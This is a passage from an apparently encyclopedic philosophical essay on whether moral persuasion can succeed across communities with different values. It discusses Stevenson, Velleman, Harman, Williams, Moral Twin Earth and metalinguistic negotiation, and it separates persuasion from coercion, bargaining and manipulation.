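# Whether moral persuasion can succeed across communities that hold different moral values

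## What counts as moral persuasion across communities?

Moral persuasion means changing a person's moral beliefs, attitudes or conduct, or a community's public norms, through communication, without force or payment. Sermons, pamphlets, private rebukes and documentary films are all attempts at it. Much of it takes place between people who already agree on most moral questions, such as two members of one congregation arguing over whether a particular lie was excusable. Persuasion is harder when the listener does not hold the values the speaker appeals to, as when a vegetarian campaigns among cattle ranchers or a government condemns another country's punishments. Philosophers have asked whether a moral demand gives such a listener any reason to comply, and psychologists have run experiments on which appeals move people. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem because their users hold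 conflicting values.

A moral community is a group whose members hold one another to shared moral standards and accept being held to them in turn. An occupying army can hold a village to a curfew, but the two do not form a moral community if the villagers see the curfew only as a danger. Two strangers on different continents who agree about everything do not form one either, because neither has ever held the other to account. In The Table's *Can an Ethics of Care Be Objective?*, the philosopher Bennett Helm describes a similar group, which he calls a "community of respect". Its members make communal norms binding on themselves by holding each other responsible to those norms.

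Helm also asks whether moral norms might belong to a single community of respect that includes all persons, leaving no outsiders. The lecture slides *Moral Standing and Community* (2024) state more bluntly that either there is no moral community or it includes everyone, and that only social conventions depend on a particular group and its way of doing things. Consensus accounts differ sharply on whom moral demands bind, holding that a demand binds a person only through what that person's own community agrees on or expects. We can leave that question open and still count communities by who in fact calls whom to account, in which case there are plainly many.

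### Persuasion, coercion, bargaining and manipulation

Robin McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, adopts a definition from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe. Persuasion is a successful, intentional effort to influence what goes on in someone's mind by communicating with them, while they keep some freedom. A sermon that fails is therefore only attempted persuasion, and a man who gives up hunting because he overheard a stranger's remark has changed his mind without anyone persuading him. McKenna adds that the change must be in the intended direction, so a speech against hunting that makes the audience keener on hunting has not persuaded them.

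The condition about freedom rules out coercion. A magistrate who jails bigamists may end bigamy in his district without changing anyone's mind, even if he also lectures them.

Bargaining is easy to confuse with persuasion because it leaves the other side free to refuse. According to Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*, the political theorist Jon Elster distinguishes arguing from bargaining by the standard each must meet. An argument must be valid, while a threat or promise must be credible, which depends on resources such as money and manpower. Suppose a donor government wants a poorer country to stop flogging thieves. Its ambassador is arguing when he explains why flogging is cruel, but he is bargaining when he makes a loan conditional on repeal of the law, even if he sincerely thinks flogging is cruel.

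Speakers sometimes obscure this distinction on purpose. Elster noticed that negotiators replace threats with warnings, which are statements about what will happen whatever the speaker does. The ambassador, for example, might observe that investors avoid countries with such laws. At the Philadelphia Convention of 1787, Gunning Bedford told the large states that if they dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find a foreign ally, and then said that he did not mean to intimidate anyone. Elster also found that self-interested delegates put their claims in impartial language because they needed to win over neutral listeners. A good argument can convince people even when the speaker does not believe it, so persuasion does not require sincerity.

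Manipulation is harder to distinguish from persuasion, since it doesn't have to involve force or payment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts of it into three rough groups, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. In the entry's running example, Irving has failed to give Tonya reasons that would change her plans, so he may exaggerate, nag, make her feel guilty, or convince her that her friends will scorn her. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, but this definition excludes nagging and guilt trips, which the target is almost certain to notice.

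Guilt and the prospect of disapproval are also ordinary tools of moral criticism. The entry allows that if Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, Irving may not be manipulating her at all when he makes her feel guilty about it. That qualification is sensible between people who share a morality, but it is hard to apply across communities that disagree about whether the plan is immoral. A campaigner who shames a rancher will call it criticism and the rancher will call it manipulation, and each will be right by his own standards. A test that both could accept has to be based on the speaker's method. The speaker must not lie or hide what he is doing, and the listener must be able to think over what he hears and reject it without facing anything worse than somebody's poor opinion of him. A frank rebuke passes this test even if it persuades largely through feelings, but an organised boycott of the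 rancher's beef fails it because refusing would cost him money.

### Four results a persuader may want

A persuader may want to change people's beliefs, attitudes, actions, or public norms, which are the standards that members of a community openly expect one another to follow and reproach one another for breaking. People tend to group all four together as "changing minds", but each can change without the others.

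Suppose a visitor gives a talk against cockfighting in a town where people watch it for fun every Sunday. Anna leaves convinced that it is wrong but still enjoys it every week. Ben would still say there is nothing wrong with it, but the sight of the birds now repels him, and he keeps going for his brothers' sake. Carla's opinion and enjoyment do not change, but she stays at home because the visitor asked her in person and she gave her word. In the next town, the same talk changes nobody's opinion or taste. But each listener assumes that the others' applause was sincere, and people begin to rebuke anyone who praises the sport in public. The fights move to a barn, and attendance stays about the same.

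These differences affect how to interpret the evidence. McKenna observes that philosophers usually take persuasion to aim at beliefs, and perhaps intentions, whereas psychologists usually speak of attitudes, meaning learned tendencies to respond well or badly to something. Attitudes rest on a mixture of beliefs, feelings and behaviour, so a speaker can shift them by influencing people's feelings without changing their beliefs. If people in an experiment give a practice lower ratings on a questionnaire, some of them may be like Ben, but the ratings don't show that any are like Carla or that a town's norm has changed.

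### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson addressed how far argument alone can produce such changes in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), and later writers still start from his answer. Two people disagree in belief when one believes something and the other disbelieves it. They disagree in attitude (which Stevenson called "interest" in 1937) when one favours something, the other opposes it, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude as it is. In his example, A wants to go to the cinema and B wants to hear the symphony. Neither has said anything false, but they still disagree, and each tries to change the other's attitude.

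Suppose A wants to see a film and B wants to go to a concert. A mentions that the film stars Greta Garbo, and B replies that Toscanini is conducting Beethoven. A's remark can work only because B already admires Garbo. That admiration, combined with the new belief that she is on tonight, makes B want to see the film. Stevenson thought that moral reasons work in the same way. Facts about a policy's effects can change a listener's view of it if the listener already cares about those kinds of effects. Argument can therefore settle a disagreement in attitude only to the extent that it rests on a disagreement in belief.

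Stevenson imagined a dispute about the dole (public payments to people out of work) to show that disagreement can remain after the facts are settled. A has a sympathetic nature and B does not. Even if they discover every consequence the dole would have, A may still call it good and B may still call it bad. In a second version, A is poor and unemployed and B is rich. Stevenson held that there is no rational method for resolving cases like these, but that there is still a "way". A can describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that B comes to feel a sympathy he did not have before. Stevenson saw no reason to scorn this, because he thought that personalities grow only by such means.

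According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Stevenson's later book *Ethics and Language* (1944) used "persuasion" only for non-rational uses of language, such as metaphor, intonation and repetition, and classed giving reasons separately. O'Keefe's wider sense, which includes both, is more useful here. Stevenson also came to stress that moral disputes nearly always mix disagreement in attitude with disagreement in belief. A union and a company that quarrel over wages want different things, and they probably also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen and what the company earns. Agreeing on every figure won't end the dispute if they still want different wages. It ends when they come to want the same wage, even if some of the figures remain in doubt.

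So telling outsiders what one's own community thinks does not yet count as persuading them. On Stevenson's view, someone who tells a thief that he ought not to steal has failed if the thief merely grants that almost everybody disapproves of stealing. Stevenson would have had doubts about Anna as well, because he held that anyone who recognises a thing as good thereby becomes somewhat more inclined to act in its favour. On that view, either Anna has picked up a faint disapproval of cockfighting that her enjoyment outweighs, or she has only learned to say the words without disapproving at all.

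Stevenson's colleague Richard Brandt objected that Stevenson counted as a reason any factual statement that a speaker thinks likely to alter attitudes. A man might turn against socialised medicine because supporting it would get him thrown out of his favourite club, and Brandt complained that the theory made this as relevant as any other consideration. Stevenson answered that calling a reason irrelevant is a judgement about how the man ought to make up his mind, whereas he was only describing how people do it. The reply is fair, but it narrows his claim that facts can resolve a moral dispute, which now means only that facts can bring the two sides to agree, whether or not they do so for good reasons.

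McKenna gives grounds for doubting that beyond the facts there is only non-rational influence. He imagines a video about factory farming with hardly any narration. It states no argument, yet viewers who turn against factory farming after watching it may be responding to real moral reasons, and no less rationally than if they had read premises and a conclusion. If so, A's moving account of poverty may give B a reason he had overlooked, and argument in a broad sense can do more than Stevenson allowed. Stevenson could reply that the video works only on viewers who can already be brought to care about animals. The question is then whether coming to care can itself be a reasonable response to what one sees. The answer matters a great deal in deep disagreements, where the parties lack the shared commitments they would need to settle the matter by argument.

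### Four degrees of distance

Stevenson's distinction lets us describe how far apart a speaker and a listener are. A basic value is one that a person does not derive from another value combined with factual beliefs. Someone may value vaccination only because it saves lives, and value lives for no further reason. The dole can illustrate all four degrees of distance.

1. The parties share basic values but differ on facts. Both want the unemployed to eat and to find work again. One thinks that the dole tides people over and the other that it keeps them idle. Good evidence about what happens to recipients could end the quarrel.

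2. The parties rank shared values differently. Both care about relieving hardship and about self-reliance, but one would give up a good deal of self-reliance to relieve hardship and the other would not. Stevenson's case of John has the same shape: he agrees with his mother about the dangers of football and wants to play anyway, though presumably he too would rather not get hurt. Facts help somewhat, because they show how much of one value a policy costs in terms of the other.

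3. The parties hold different basic values. This is Stevenson's sympathetic A and cold B, with every fact agreed. B may be a strict moralist who never breaks a promise and despises those who do. The suffering of strangers simply has no place among the things he cares about, so A must either appeal to something else that B values or try to change what B values.

4. The listener recognises no moral community at all. Picture a swindler who draws the dole under six names. He can predict other people's indignation as he might predict rain, but he holds nobody to moral standards and accepts nobody's right to hold him to any. A speaker can still appeal to his wants, and perhaps to his feelings, but not to a standard that he accepts.

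It is often hard to tell which degree of disagreement two communities have. Stevenson reached the third degree by supposing that A and B had found out everything about the dole, but nobody ever knows that much. A dispute that has continued despite a great deal of evidence may still rest on a factual belief that neither side has stated. The claim that two communities differ in their basic values is therefore better treated as a hypothesis, even when their quarrel is long or bitter.

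Stevenson thought moral differences tend to follow the borders of communities because people who live together influence each other's attitudes. One person calls a thing good, and a second adopts the approval and passes the judgement on to a third, until the community shares roughly the same attitudes. Widely separated communities influence each other less, so their attitudes stay different. On this account, outsiders are hard to persuade largely because they hear so little from one another, and nothing about their values as such makes persuasion impossible.

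Most people belong to more than one such circle, though. The company's negotiator in the wage dispute might attend the same church as the union's negotiator, have a sister on the shop floor, and belong to a club whose members regard any wage rise as weakness. To the union's negotiator, he is an outsider on questions of pay but a fellow member on questions of charity. So being an outsider is a matter of degree and depends on the question at issue. A man who could not persuade him as a trade unionist may find, as a fellow parishioner, that they differ only over how much weight to give to things they both value.

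## Do people with different moralities disagree, or talk past each other?

Two communities disagree about a moral question only if both are answering the same question. Some relativists deny that they are. They think that "wrong" works like "tall". A man may be tall for one people and short for another, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is simply tall. In the same way, an act may be wrong by one community's standards and permissible by another's, with no further fact about whether it is simply wrong. Philosophers call this a contextualist account of moral language, because it holds that what a speaker asserts with a moral sentence depends on the standards that apply in the context.

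Suppose the Kikuyu say that female circumcision is not wrong and the Mbuti say that it is. The philosopher J. David Velleman uses this example in *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (2013), where he says relativism implies that both may be speaking the truth. The Kikuyu are talking about what is wrong for the Kikuyu, and the Mbuti about what is wrong for the Mbuti. An Mbuti who tried to prove the Kikuyu mistaken would then be like someone in Sydney who phones London in January to insist that it is summer.

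### Velleman's argument from types of action

Velleman also argues that many communities share too little common ground to contradict each other. He starts from the claim that people act under descriptions. A woman who raises her hand at an auction is making a bid, but the same movement could not be a bid where no one had heard of auctions.

Velleman next argues that communities invent these descriptions. He allows that the world may have a structure of its own for our eyes to pick out, but he thinks it contains no ready-made kinds of action. People choose from a stock of recognised actions, which they need to share with those around them because they have to read one another quickly. On a crowded pavement, for example, each walker has to make it plain whether she is strolling, rushing for a light or stopping to beg.

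Different communities have built up different stocks of actions. The anthropologist Edwin Ardener reported that the Ibo word usually translated as "hand" covers the arm to just below the shoulder. English speakers therefore see a handshake and an arm-grip as two greetings, while the Ibo see a cooler and a warmer version of the same greeting. Velleman's last premise is that people can disagree about what someone may do only if they agree about which actions there are. He concludes that communities with different stocks of actions neither agree nor disagree, and that the question of which is right is moot.

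Velleman's best-known example concerns lying. Russian distinguishes *lozh*, an outright lie, from *vranyo*, a kind of tall story. The teller of *vranyo* does not quite expect anyone to believe him, but he counts on his listeners to keep a straight face. Velleman borrows an anecdote about a Soviet visitor to England who told his host that the son of an émigré they both knew had gone back to Moscow, published a book and changed his name. The host, a close friend of the family, knew that every word was untrue but listened politely. English speakers would call both kinds of story lying. Velleman infers that if English speakers lack the act of *vranyo*, Russians do not quite have the English act of lying either.

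Velleman thinks outsiders can still understand foreign practices. The Javanese have a practice called *étok-étok*, or "proper lying", in which a man might, for no particular reason, tell a boy that he does not know where the boy's father went. Anthropologists can explain this to outsiders. But an outsider who wants to criticise it must compare it with the other things a Javanese speaker could have said, and Velleman says she is then disagreeing "as one Javanese with another".

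Antti Kauppinen (2015), in a review of *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, asks whether a Russian speaker can deliberately mislead someone to gain an advantage. He plainly can, and that description fits such acts in both Moscow and London, whatever people there call them. Someone who believes in universal moral principles need not object to harmless *vranyo*. She objects to deceit with certain features, and Kauppinen thinks it most likely that some *lozh* and some *vranyo* have them while others do not. Suppose a dealer sells a lame horse to a trusting buyer and swears that it is sound. Even if he later calls this only *vranyo*, he has still deliberately misled the buyer for gain.

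I think this reply defeats the general conclusion. Velleman's own example of the Kikuyu and the Mbuti depends on a description of the practice that both peoples could understand, and he grants that they have a practical disagreement over how to treat young women. He argues separately that reasons for acting hold only from within a community's point of view, but that argument concerns whether a demand binds outsiders, and differences in vocabulary do not support it.

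The argument does show how particular accusations can be mistaken. If the English host had called his visitor a liar, he would have been accusing him of trying to create a false belief, which the visitor was not quite doing. Velleman's account also suggests a way to persuade people without accusing them. He observes that inventing a new type of action changes the options people have. An outsider in a village where men answer every insult with a fight might teach them a form of public apology, and some of them might adopt it before anyone has argued that fighting is wrong.

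### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment that makes it hard to believe that people with different moralities merely talk past each other. They were arguing against the philosopher Richard Boyd's theory that moral words refer to whatever natural property causally regulates their use. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a blog post on the argument, gives the example that if our praise and blame respond to whether acts maximise happiness, then on Boyd's theory "right" refers to maximising happiness.

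Now imagine a planet almost exactly like ours, except that people's use of "right" responds to a different property, one that a follower of Kant would favour. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, the inhabitants normally regard what is "right" as especially important when deciding what to do, so visitors from Earth would be strongly inclined to treat it as a moral word. Suppose an Earthling says that it is right to kill one innocent person to save five, and a Twin Earthling says that it is not. Boyd's theory implies that they are talking about different properties and that both may be correct. Horgan and Timmons expect us to find this incredible, because the two seem to disagree about whether to kill the innocent person.

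On the philosopher Hilary Putnam's original Twin Earth, what people call "water" is a different chemical from ours. When they say that "water" is not H2O, nobody thinks they are contradicting us, since they are talking about something else. Horgan and Timmons take the contrast to show that "right" does not work like "water".

The argument rests on our intuition about an imaginary case, and some philosophers distrust that intuition. David Merli's *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that Horgan and Timmons left out too much detail, and that the example loses its force once we fill it in. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend the intuition against Jorn Sonderholm, who had tried to explain it away. Kauppinen draws on ordinary speech instead, pointing out how odd it is to say "Torture is wrong, but it's not wrong for ISIS to torture". The second half contradicts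 the first, which it would not do if "wrong" implicitly meant "wrong for us". This is good evidence about what people mean when they condemn torture, but it does not prove that a universal standard exists, since they could all be mistaken about that.

Horgan and Timmons infer from the disagreement between the two planets that their inhabitants must mean the same thing by "right", and many other philosophers have made the same kind of inference. A. J. Ayer reasoned in reverse. He held that a man who calls thrift a virtue and another who calls it a vice do not contradict each other, and he concluded that people never really dispute about questions of value. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, reject the inference. They locate disagreement in people's attitudes, including their beliefs, desires and plans, which can conflict even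 when the sentences people utter are compatible. If they are right, two communities can disagree without a shared standard, and there are several accounts of how.

### A clash of attitudes

Expressivists hold that moral sentences express attitudes such as approval instead of describing facts. R. M. Hare illustrated the view in 1952 with a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals. Both he and the islanders use "good" as a general term of praise, but he praises the meek and gentle, while they praise bold men who collect more scalps than average. Hare argued that if "good" simply meant "productive of maximum scalps" on the island, the two sides would not be disagreeing. He thought they plainly do disagree, and that they can because both use the word to commend. Plunkett and Sundell discuss the case because it has been influential, but they reject the stereotype it draws on.

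The missionary and the islanders have what Stevenson called a disagreement in attitude. To persuade the islanders, the missionary has to change what they admire. He might tell them something they did not know about the men they kill, or get them to feel what a victim's children feel. On this view, he succeeds when scalp-collecting disgusts them, even if he hasn't shown them a moral fact they had missed.

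Relativists can borrow the idea by saying that "wrong" describes an act by the speaker's standards and also expresses support for those standards. Sodoma (2021), in *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, finds versions of this view in Gilbert Harman and David Wong, but thinks it fails to explain why moral disagreement can give people reason to reconsider their views. Suppose friends are splitting a restaurant bill, and one calculates that each owes $43 while another gets $45. Both now have reason to check their sums. If they disagreed about whether liquorice is tasty, neither would have anything to check. Sodoma thinks moral disputes are more like the first case than disputes about taste are. But if no attitude is more correct than another, a clash of attitudes gives neither side a reason to think again, so the islanders would have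 little reason to listen to the missionary, even though the missionary would have a motive for talking to them.

The objection applies only to differences that remain after both sides agree on the facts. If the islanders admire scalp-collectors because they believe that every victim was a murderer, they can check whether that is true.

### A dispute over how to use the word

Plunkett and Sundell's own proposal starts from an observation by the linguist Chris Barker. If someone says "He's tall" about a man everyone present can see, she is telling them how tall a person has to be to count as tall in that context, since they can already see his height. If a listener replies "No, he isn't", the two are arguing about the threshold. When they are arguing about where the threshold ought to be, Plunkett and Sundell call the dispute a metalinguistic negotiation.

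Two officials may agree on every detail of waterboarding and still argue over whether it is torture. Each may be applying the word correctly by his own definition, but they keep arguing because it matters a great deal which definition people use. Sodoma extends this analysis to communities with different moralities. When a member of one community says that eating animals is wrong and a member of another denies it, each says something true by the standards of their own community. Each is also urging that "wrong" should refer to those standards.

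Persuasion would then consist in getting another community to use its moral words differently. This matters because, as Plunkett and Sundell point out, people use such words to decide how to treat others and what to hold one another responsible for. Suppose a campaigner convinces a community of herders to call slaughter "wrong", but they then coin a new word for the acts they actually reproach each other for, and don't apply it to slaughter. She has changed nothing she cared about, because the herders still don't reproach each other for slaughter. To succeed, she must get them to apply to slaughter whichever word they use to hold each other responsible.

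This example also suggests a limit to the theory. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that metalinguistic negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The herders and the campaigner can agree on how to use "wrong" and still disagree about the animals, which supports at least her claim that metalinguistic negotiation isn't necessary.

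Another objection is that people in a moral dispute would deny that they are arguing about language. Plunkett and Sundell reply that people can speak a language well while holding false theories about how it works. It is harder to explain why distant communities would negotiate over how to use moral words. Two cooks who share a pot of chilli need to settle what counts as "spicy", but peoples on different continents may have nothing to coordinate. Sodoma answers that coordination is only one reason for such disputes. She prefers the negotiation account because it allows moral disagreement between communities to give people a reason to reconsider their views.

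### A demand on the hearer

People often make moral claims to get a particular person to act. Wong, whom Sodoma quotes, calls one kind of moral conflict "illocutionary and pragmatic", meaning that it lies in what speakers are doing with their words and not in whether those words are true. One way to develop this idea is to treat "That's wrong", said to a woman about to beat her donkey, as a demand that she not do it. Demands are neither true nor false, but they can still conflict, as "Shut the gate" and "Leave the gate open" do, because nobody can obey both.

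Contextualists can accept this too. Gunnar Björnsson and Stephen Finlay, for instance, treat moral judgements as relative to standards and to information. A contextualist can say that "That's wrong" is true only relative to the speaker's standards, and that the speaker presses those standards on the hearer by leaving them unmentioned. If he said "That's wrong by the standards of my village", the woman could agree with him and keep beating the donkey.

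On this account, a speaker persuades a listener when she accepts his demand, which she might do without changing her view of the act. Carla stayed away from the cockfight because a visitor asked her to and she gave her word. She met the visitor's demand, but her opinions and tastes didn't change. An expressivist would say the visitor failed to persuade her.

The account of moral claims as demands fits a face-to-face rebuke better than condemnation of the dead. Somebody who writes in her diary that Roman slavery was wrong is not making a demand of any Roman, yet she surely disagrees with the slaveholders. It is easier to explain this disagreement as a clash of attitudes. A theorist could combine the two accounts by saying that moral claims always express an attitude and sometimes also make a demand.

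### Persuasion without contradiction

So people with different moralities can talk past each other, as the English host would have done if he had called his visitor a liar. Even then, one can still persuade the other, because a speaker can change a listener's mind or conduct even if the two never assert and deny the same sentence.

Suppose Velleman is right about the word "wrong", and an Mbuti visitor and a Kikuyu mother would both speak truly if they used it. The visitor can still describe what the cutting does to girls without using the word. Kauppinen remarks that if the Kikuyu have a reason to give up the practice, it lies in the girls' suffering and does not depend on the Western way of life. The mother may already know about the pain and think it worth bearing, and then the visitor will need a different argument. But if she learns from the visitor how many girls fall ill afterwards,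 and keeps her daughter at home as a result, the visitor has persuaded her.

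## Does a moral demand apply to someone who rejects the morality behind it?

A parking rule applies to every driver in the town, including one who thinks it absurd and would lose nothing by ignoring it. Many philosophers think moral demands are different, because a person who ought not to do something must have a reason not to do it, and a reason must be something that could motivate that person. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, drew this contrast with the law and concluded that some people are not subject to moral demands that apply to most of their neighbours. When the Mbuti visitor tells the Kikuyu mother that she must not have her daughter cut, the mother may understand the demand and still have no reason to obey it.

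### Williams on reasons and motives

This line of thought draws on the English philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) that a person's reasons depend on what he called her "subjective motivational set". The set includes her desires, loyalties, projects, habits of judgement and usual emotional reactions. She has a reason to do something only if she could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from that set. Williams called such reasons internal.

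A person's internal reasons can differ from what they feel like doing. In Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. He has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, because his wish to do so depends on a mistake. A person may also have a reason that they haven't noticed. Williams understood deliberation broadly. It includes working out how to fit several projects together and vividly imagining an outcome, which can create a new desire.

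He contrasted this with the case of Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen comes from a family of soldiers, and his relatives insist that he has a reason to join the army, but he hates everything about military life. If they mean that he has a reason even though nothing he cares about could lead him to enlist, they are claiming that he has an external reason. Williams doubted that such claims are ever true. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998), however, Immanuel Kant thought that knowing something is the right thing to do is enough to give me a reason to do it.

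### Harman's implicit agreements

In 1975, the American philosopher Gilbert Harman published a theory of morality based on a similar view of reasons, in a paper since reissued in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015). He thinks morality arises when people reach an implicit agreement about how to treat one another. A group has such an agreement when each member intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to follow them too. Players in an orchestra have this kind of agreement, though few of them could state its principles.

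Harman ties only some moral judgements, which he calls inner judgements, to these agreements. They include the claims that someone ought to have done something and that he was wrong not to do it. An inner judgement implies that the person had reasons to act differently and that the speaker endorses those reasons. Calling a man evil or an institution unjust, or saying that there ought to be fewer murders, does not imply this.

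Harman supports the distinction with some odd cases. Suppose intelligent beings from outer space land on Earth and care nothing for human life. We would fight them and think them terrible enemies, but Harman finds it strange to say it would be wrong of them to attack us. He says the same about a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up honouring the "family" and despising everyone else. The man has orders to kill a bank manager named Bernard J. Ortcutt, and a moral argument against doing so would only make him laugh. The police should hunt him down, but Harman thinks we misuse language if we say he ought not to kill Ortcutt, because this implies our moral considerations carry some weight with him.

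Harman also thinks it sounds too weak to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews. He compares Hitler with Stalin to argue that the enormity of the crime doesn't explain this. An admirer might imagine that Stalin foresaw with horror that he would kill millions, but went ahead in anguish because he expected the alternative to be even worse. Harman finds it less odd to say that it was wrong of *this* Stalin to act as he did, because he cared about the lives we would cite against him. Harman thinks such considerations could not have moved Hitler. He is still willing to say that what Hitler did was wrong and that Hitler was evil.

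Harman states the theory as a relation with four terms, Ought(A, D, C, M), which means roughly that, given agent A's motivating attitudes M and considerations C, the best reasons support A's doing D. A speaker who tells A what he morally ought to do normally assumes that A shares M with her. Harman also hypothesizes that M consists of intentions to keep an agreement. His evidence is that most people think it worse to harm someone than to fail to help. They would not let a doctor cut up one patient and use his organs to save five others. Harman argues that everyone gains from a rule against harm, whereas a strict rule of mutual aid would mostly burden the rich and strong, so they would accept only a weak one. The philosopher Loren Lomasky is unconvinced. In *Harman's Moral Relativism*, he reports Christopher New's objection that a strong, poor man might do better by robbing a weak, rich one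 than by agreeing to leave him alone.

In his 1978 paper, Harman added that a demand can apply to someone who doesn't accept it, provided he rejects it only because he is ignorant of the facts, hasn't thought things through, or has a defect such as confusion or mental illness. Harman believes that some professional killers have none of these excuses.

### Velleman's drive to be intelligible

Velleman argues that local norms bind the people who live under them, and this argument is separate from his failed one, based on types of action, that communities cannot disagree. He bases the norms' authority on a drive to live among other people as a person among persons, rather than on fear of punishment or a wish to fit in, because morality binds people who don't care about either. Living this way again depends on people being able to understand one another quickly. He compares everyday life to a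 Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human being in conversation. If someone's behaviour makes no sense to others, they may stop talking to him and treat him as mentally ill or too weird to bother with.

People interpret one another by assuming that others share most of their beliefs and desires, so a person has to be fairly ordinary to be understood. A community's mores are the ways of thinking, feeling and acting that its members have converged on.

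Velleman thinks that this convergence gives reasons their force. Imagine a community that admires the rich. One member says that the others admire the wrong sort of person, and they ask him why. If his answers never arrive at anything they ordinarily care about, his attempt at justification will "fall flat". He can still say that he just doesn't admire the rich, but then he has given up on justifying himself. So in that community, a woman's wealth is a reason to admire her. The fact that everybody admires the rich is not a further reason. Velleman likens this shared admiration to a planet's gravity, which gives a rock its weight without being part of the rock.

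On Velleman's view, the Kikuyu may have reasons to practise female circumcision, while Westerners have reasons to abhor it, because each group's reasons depend on its own way of life. He thinks asking whose reasons are the real ones makes no more sense than asking what a rock weighs apart from any gravitational field.

### Bicchieri's social norms

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines more exactly what it is for a community to have a norm. A rule for some type of situation is a social norm in a population if enough members know of the rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions. The first is that they believe enough other people follow it, which is an empirical expectation. The second is that they believe enough other people expect them to follow it, and may punish them if they don't, which is a normative expectation. Bicchieri calls these preferences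 "conditional" because people who have them would rather not follow the rule without these beliefs.

The townspeople who saw nothing wrong with cockfighting but rebuked anyone who praised it were following a social norm, because each believed that the others expected the rebuke. A man who carries an umbrella because he dislikes getting wet is not following one, since he would carry it whatever his neighbours did or thought.

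Bicchieri's definition describes social norms without implying that anyone ought to follow them. To turn it into a consensus account, we would have to add that a moral demand binds a person only where such a norm is in force. Bicchieri doesn't make this claim, and she contrasts social norms with moral rules that people are committed to following whatever others do. But her definition shows what a consensus could consist of, and under it people need not approve of the rules they enforce.

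### Why outsiders might seem powerless

These accounts invite a pessimistic argument about persuasion:

1. A moral demand applies to a person only if she has a reason to comply with it.
2. Her reasons for complying with moral demands come from the norms of her own community.
3. An outsider's demand rests on norms that her community does not share.
4. So the outsider's demand gives her no reason to comply, and it does not apply to her.
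5. So the outsider cannot persuade her.

Even if steps 1 to 4 are true, step 5 does not follow, because the outsider may have more to offer than the demand itself. A doctor has no authority over a man who smokes, and her telling him to stop may give him no reason to do so. But she can show him an X-ray of his lungs. If he wants to live, he has a reason to stop, and he would have it even if he had never met her.

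Harman describes a society with a long tradition of hereditary slavery that everyone accepts, including the slaves. Other parts of the society's moral understanding imply that nobody should own slaves, but people fail to notice this only because they believe a myth that slaves are subhuman. Anyone who exposes the myth, including an outsider, can show the owners that they ought to free their slaves by the standards of their own agreement. Velleman likewise allows that circumcision may violate other Kikuyu mores, and that an outsider could point out the conflict. He thinks relativism gives us no reason to despair of such conversations, although we have to accept that they might end without common ground.

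A persuader can also appeal to motives that have little to do with communal norms. The Kikuyu mother, for example, loves her daughter and dislikes seeing her in pain. Williams counted personal loyalties among the sources of reasons, so step 2 is too strong even under the theory that inspired it.

If the listener has no suitable motive, the outsider can try to give her one. Stevenson's A hoped to do this when he described the sufferings of the poor to the unsympathetic B. Harman himself notes that a speaker may pretend that someone is sensitive to a moral consideration in order to make him so. Parents do this with their children, and politicians do it in speeches meant to revive a lapsed sense of morality in government. Philosophers call blame that works this way "proleptic".

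It is often unclear whether a persuader has created a reason or uncovered one. Suppose a visitor describes an infection to a mother so vividly that she begins to worry about it for the first time. She had a reason to worry all along if imagining the infection counts as sound deliberation, and otherwise she acquired it during the conversation. The visitor doesn't need to know which is true, because the mother changes her mind either way.

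### Is it senseless to reproach the gangster?

Lomasky disputes a basic premise of the argument. He accepts that it is odd to tell the employee of Murder, Incorporated that he ought not to kill Ortcutt, but denies that the remark misuses language. He contrasts it with senseless remarks, such as telling a station wagon that it ought not to have run over a pedestrian, or reproaching a brain-damaged man who strokes a frightened child's hair and cannot understand any criticism.

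The gangster, by contrast, would understand and probably agree if someone told him that we all have our jobs to do and that he ought to get it over with. Lomasky argues that if "You ought to kill Ortcutt" makes sense, then "You ought not to kill Ortcutt" should too. There might even be a good reason to tell somebody else that the gangster ought not to do it, and Lomasky imagines an earnest follower of Kant who is horrified by murder but worries that the gangster has made a promise and ought to keep it. Lomasky concludes that we hesitate to reproach the gangster himself only because it would be pointless.

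Harman could reply that the two sentences depend on different codes. The gangster agrees that, by the family's standards, he ought to kill Ortcutt, whereas his critic relies on standards the gangster doesn't accept. But Harman was using the oddity of the critic's sentence to show that "ought" depends on a shared code, so he can't assume that it does in order to answer Lomasky's counterexample. Lomasky has the better case about language. Plenty of people say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the Holocaust, and they don't feel they have misspoken.

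This does not refute the claim about reasons. If Williams is right about what reasons are, the gangster may understand that by our standards he ought not to kill Ortcutt and still have no reason to spare him. Lomasky's diagnosis is nevertheless more encouraging to a persuader than Harman's. If the remark is only pointless, as Lomasky thinks, it may have a point later, for example once the gangster has seen a friend murdered and no longer finds the subject funny. If it breaks the rules of language, as Harman thinks, repeating it later will break them again.

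### Do we justify ourselves only to our neighbours?

Kauppinen objects to Velleman's claim that people justify their attitudes by showing that those attitudes are ordinary. The ordinary way of arresting black people may be brutal, he says, and an officer can hardly defend himself by pointing that out. Velleman can answer that most people in the officer's community presumably want arrests to make them safer, so they can criticise brutality for failing to do so. Kauppinen recognises this reply, but objects that all criticism would still ultimately have to appeal to something the community happens to want.

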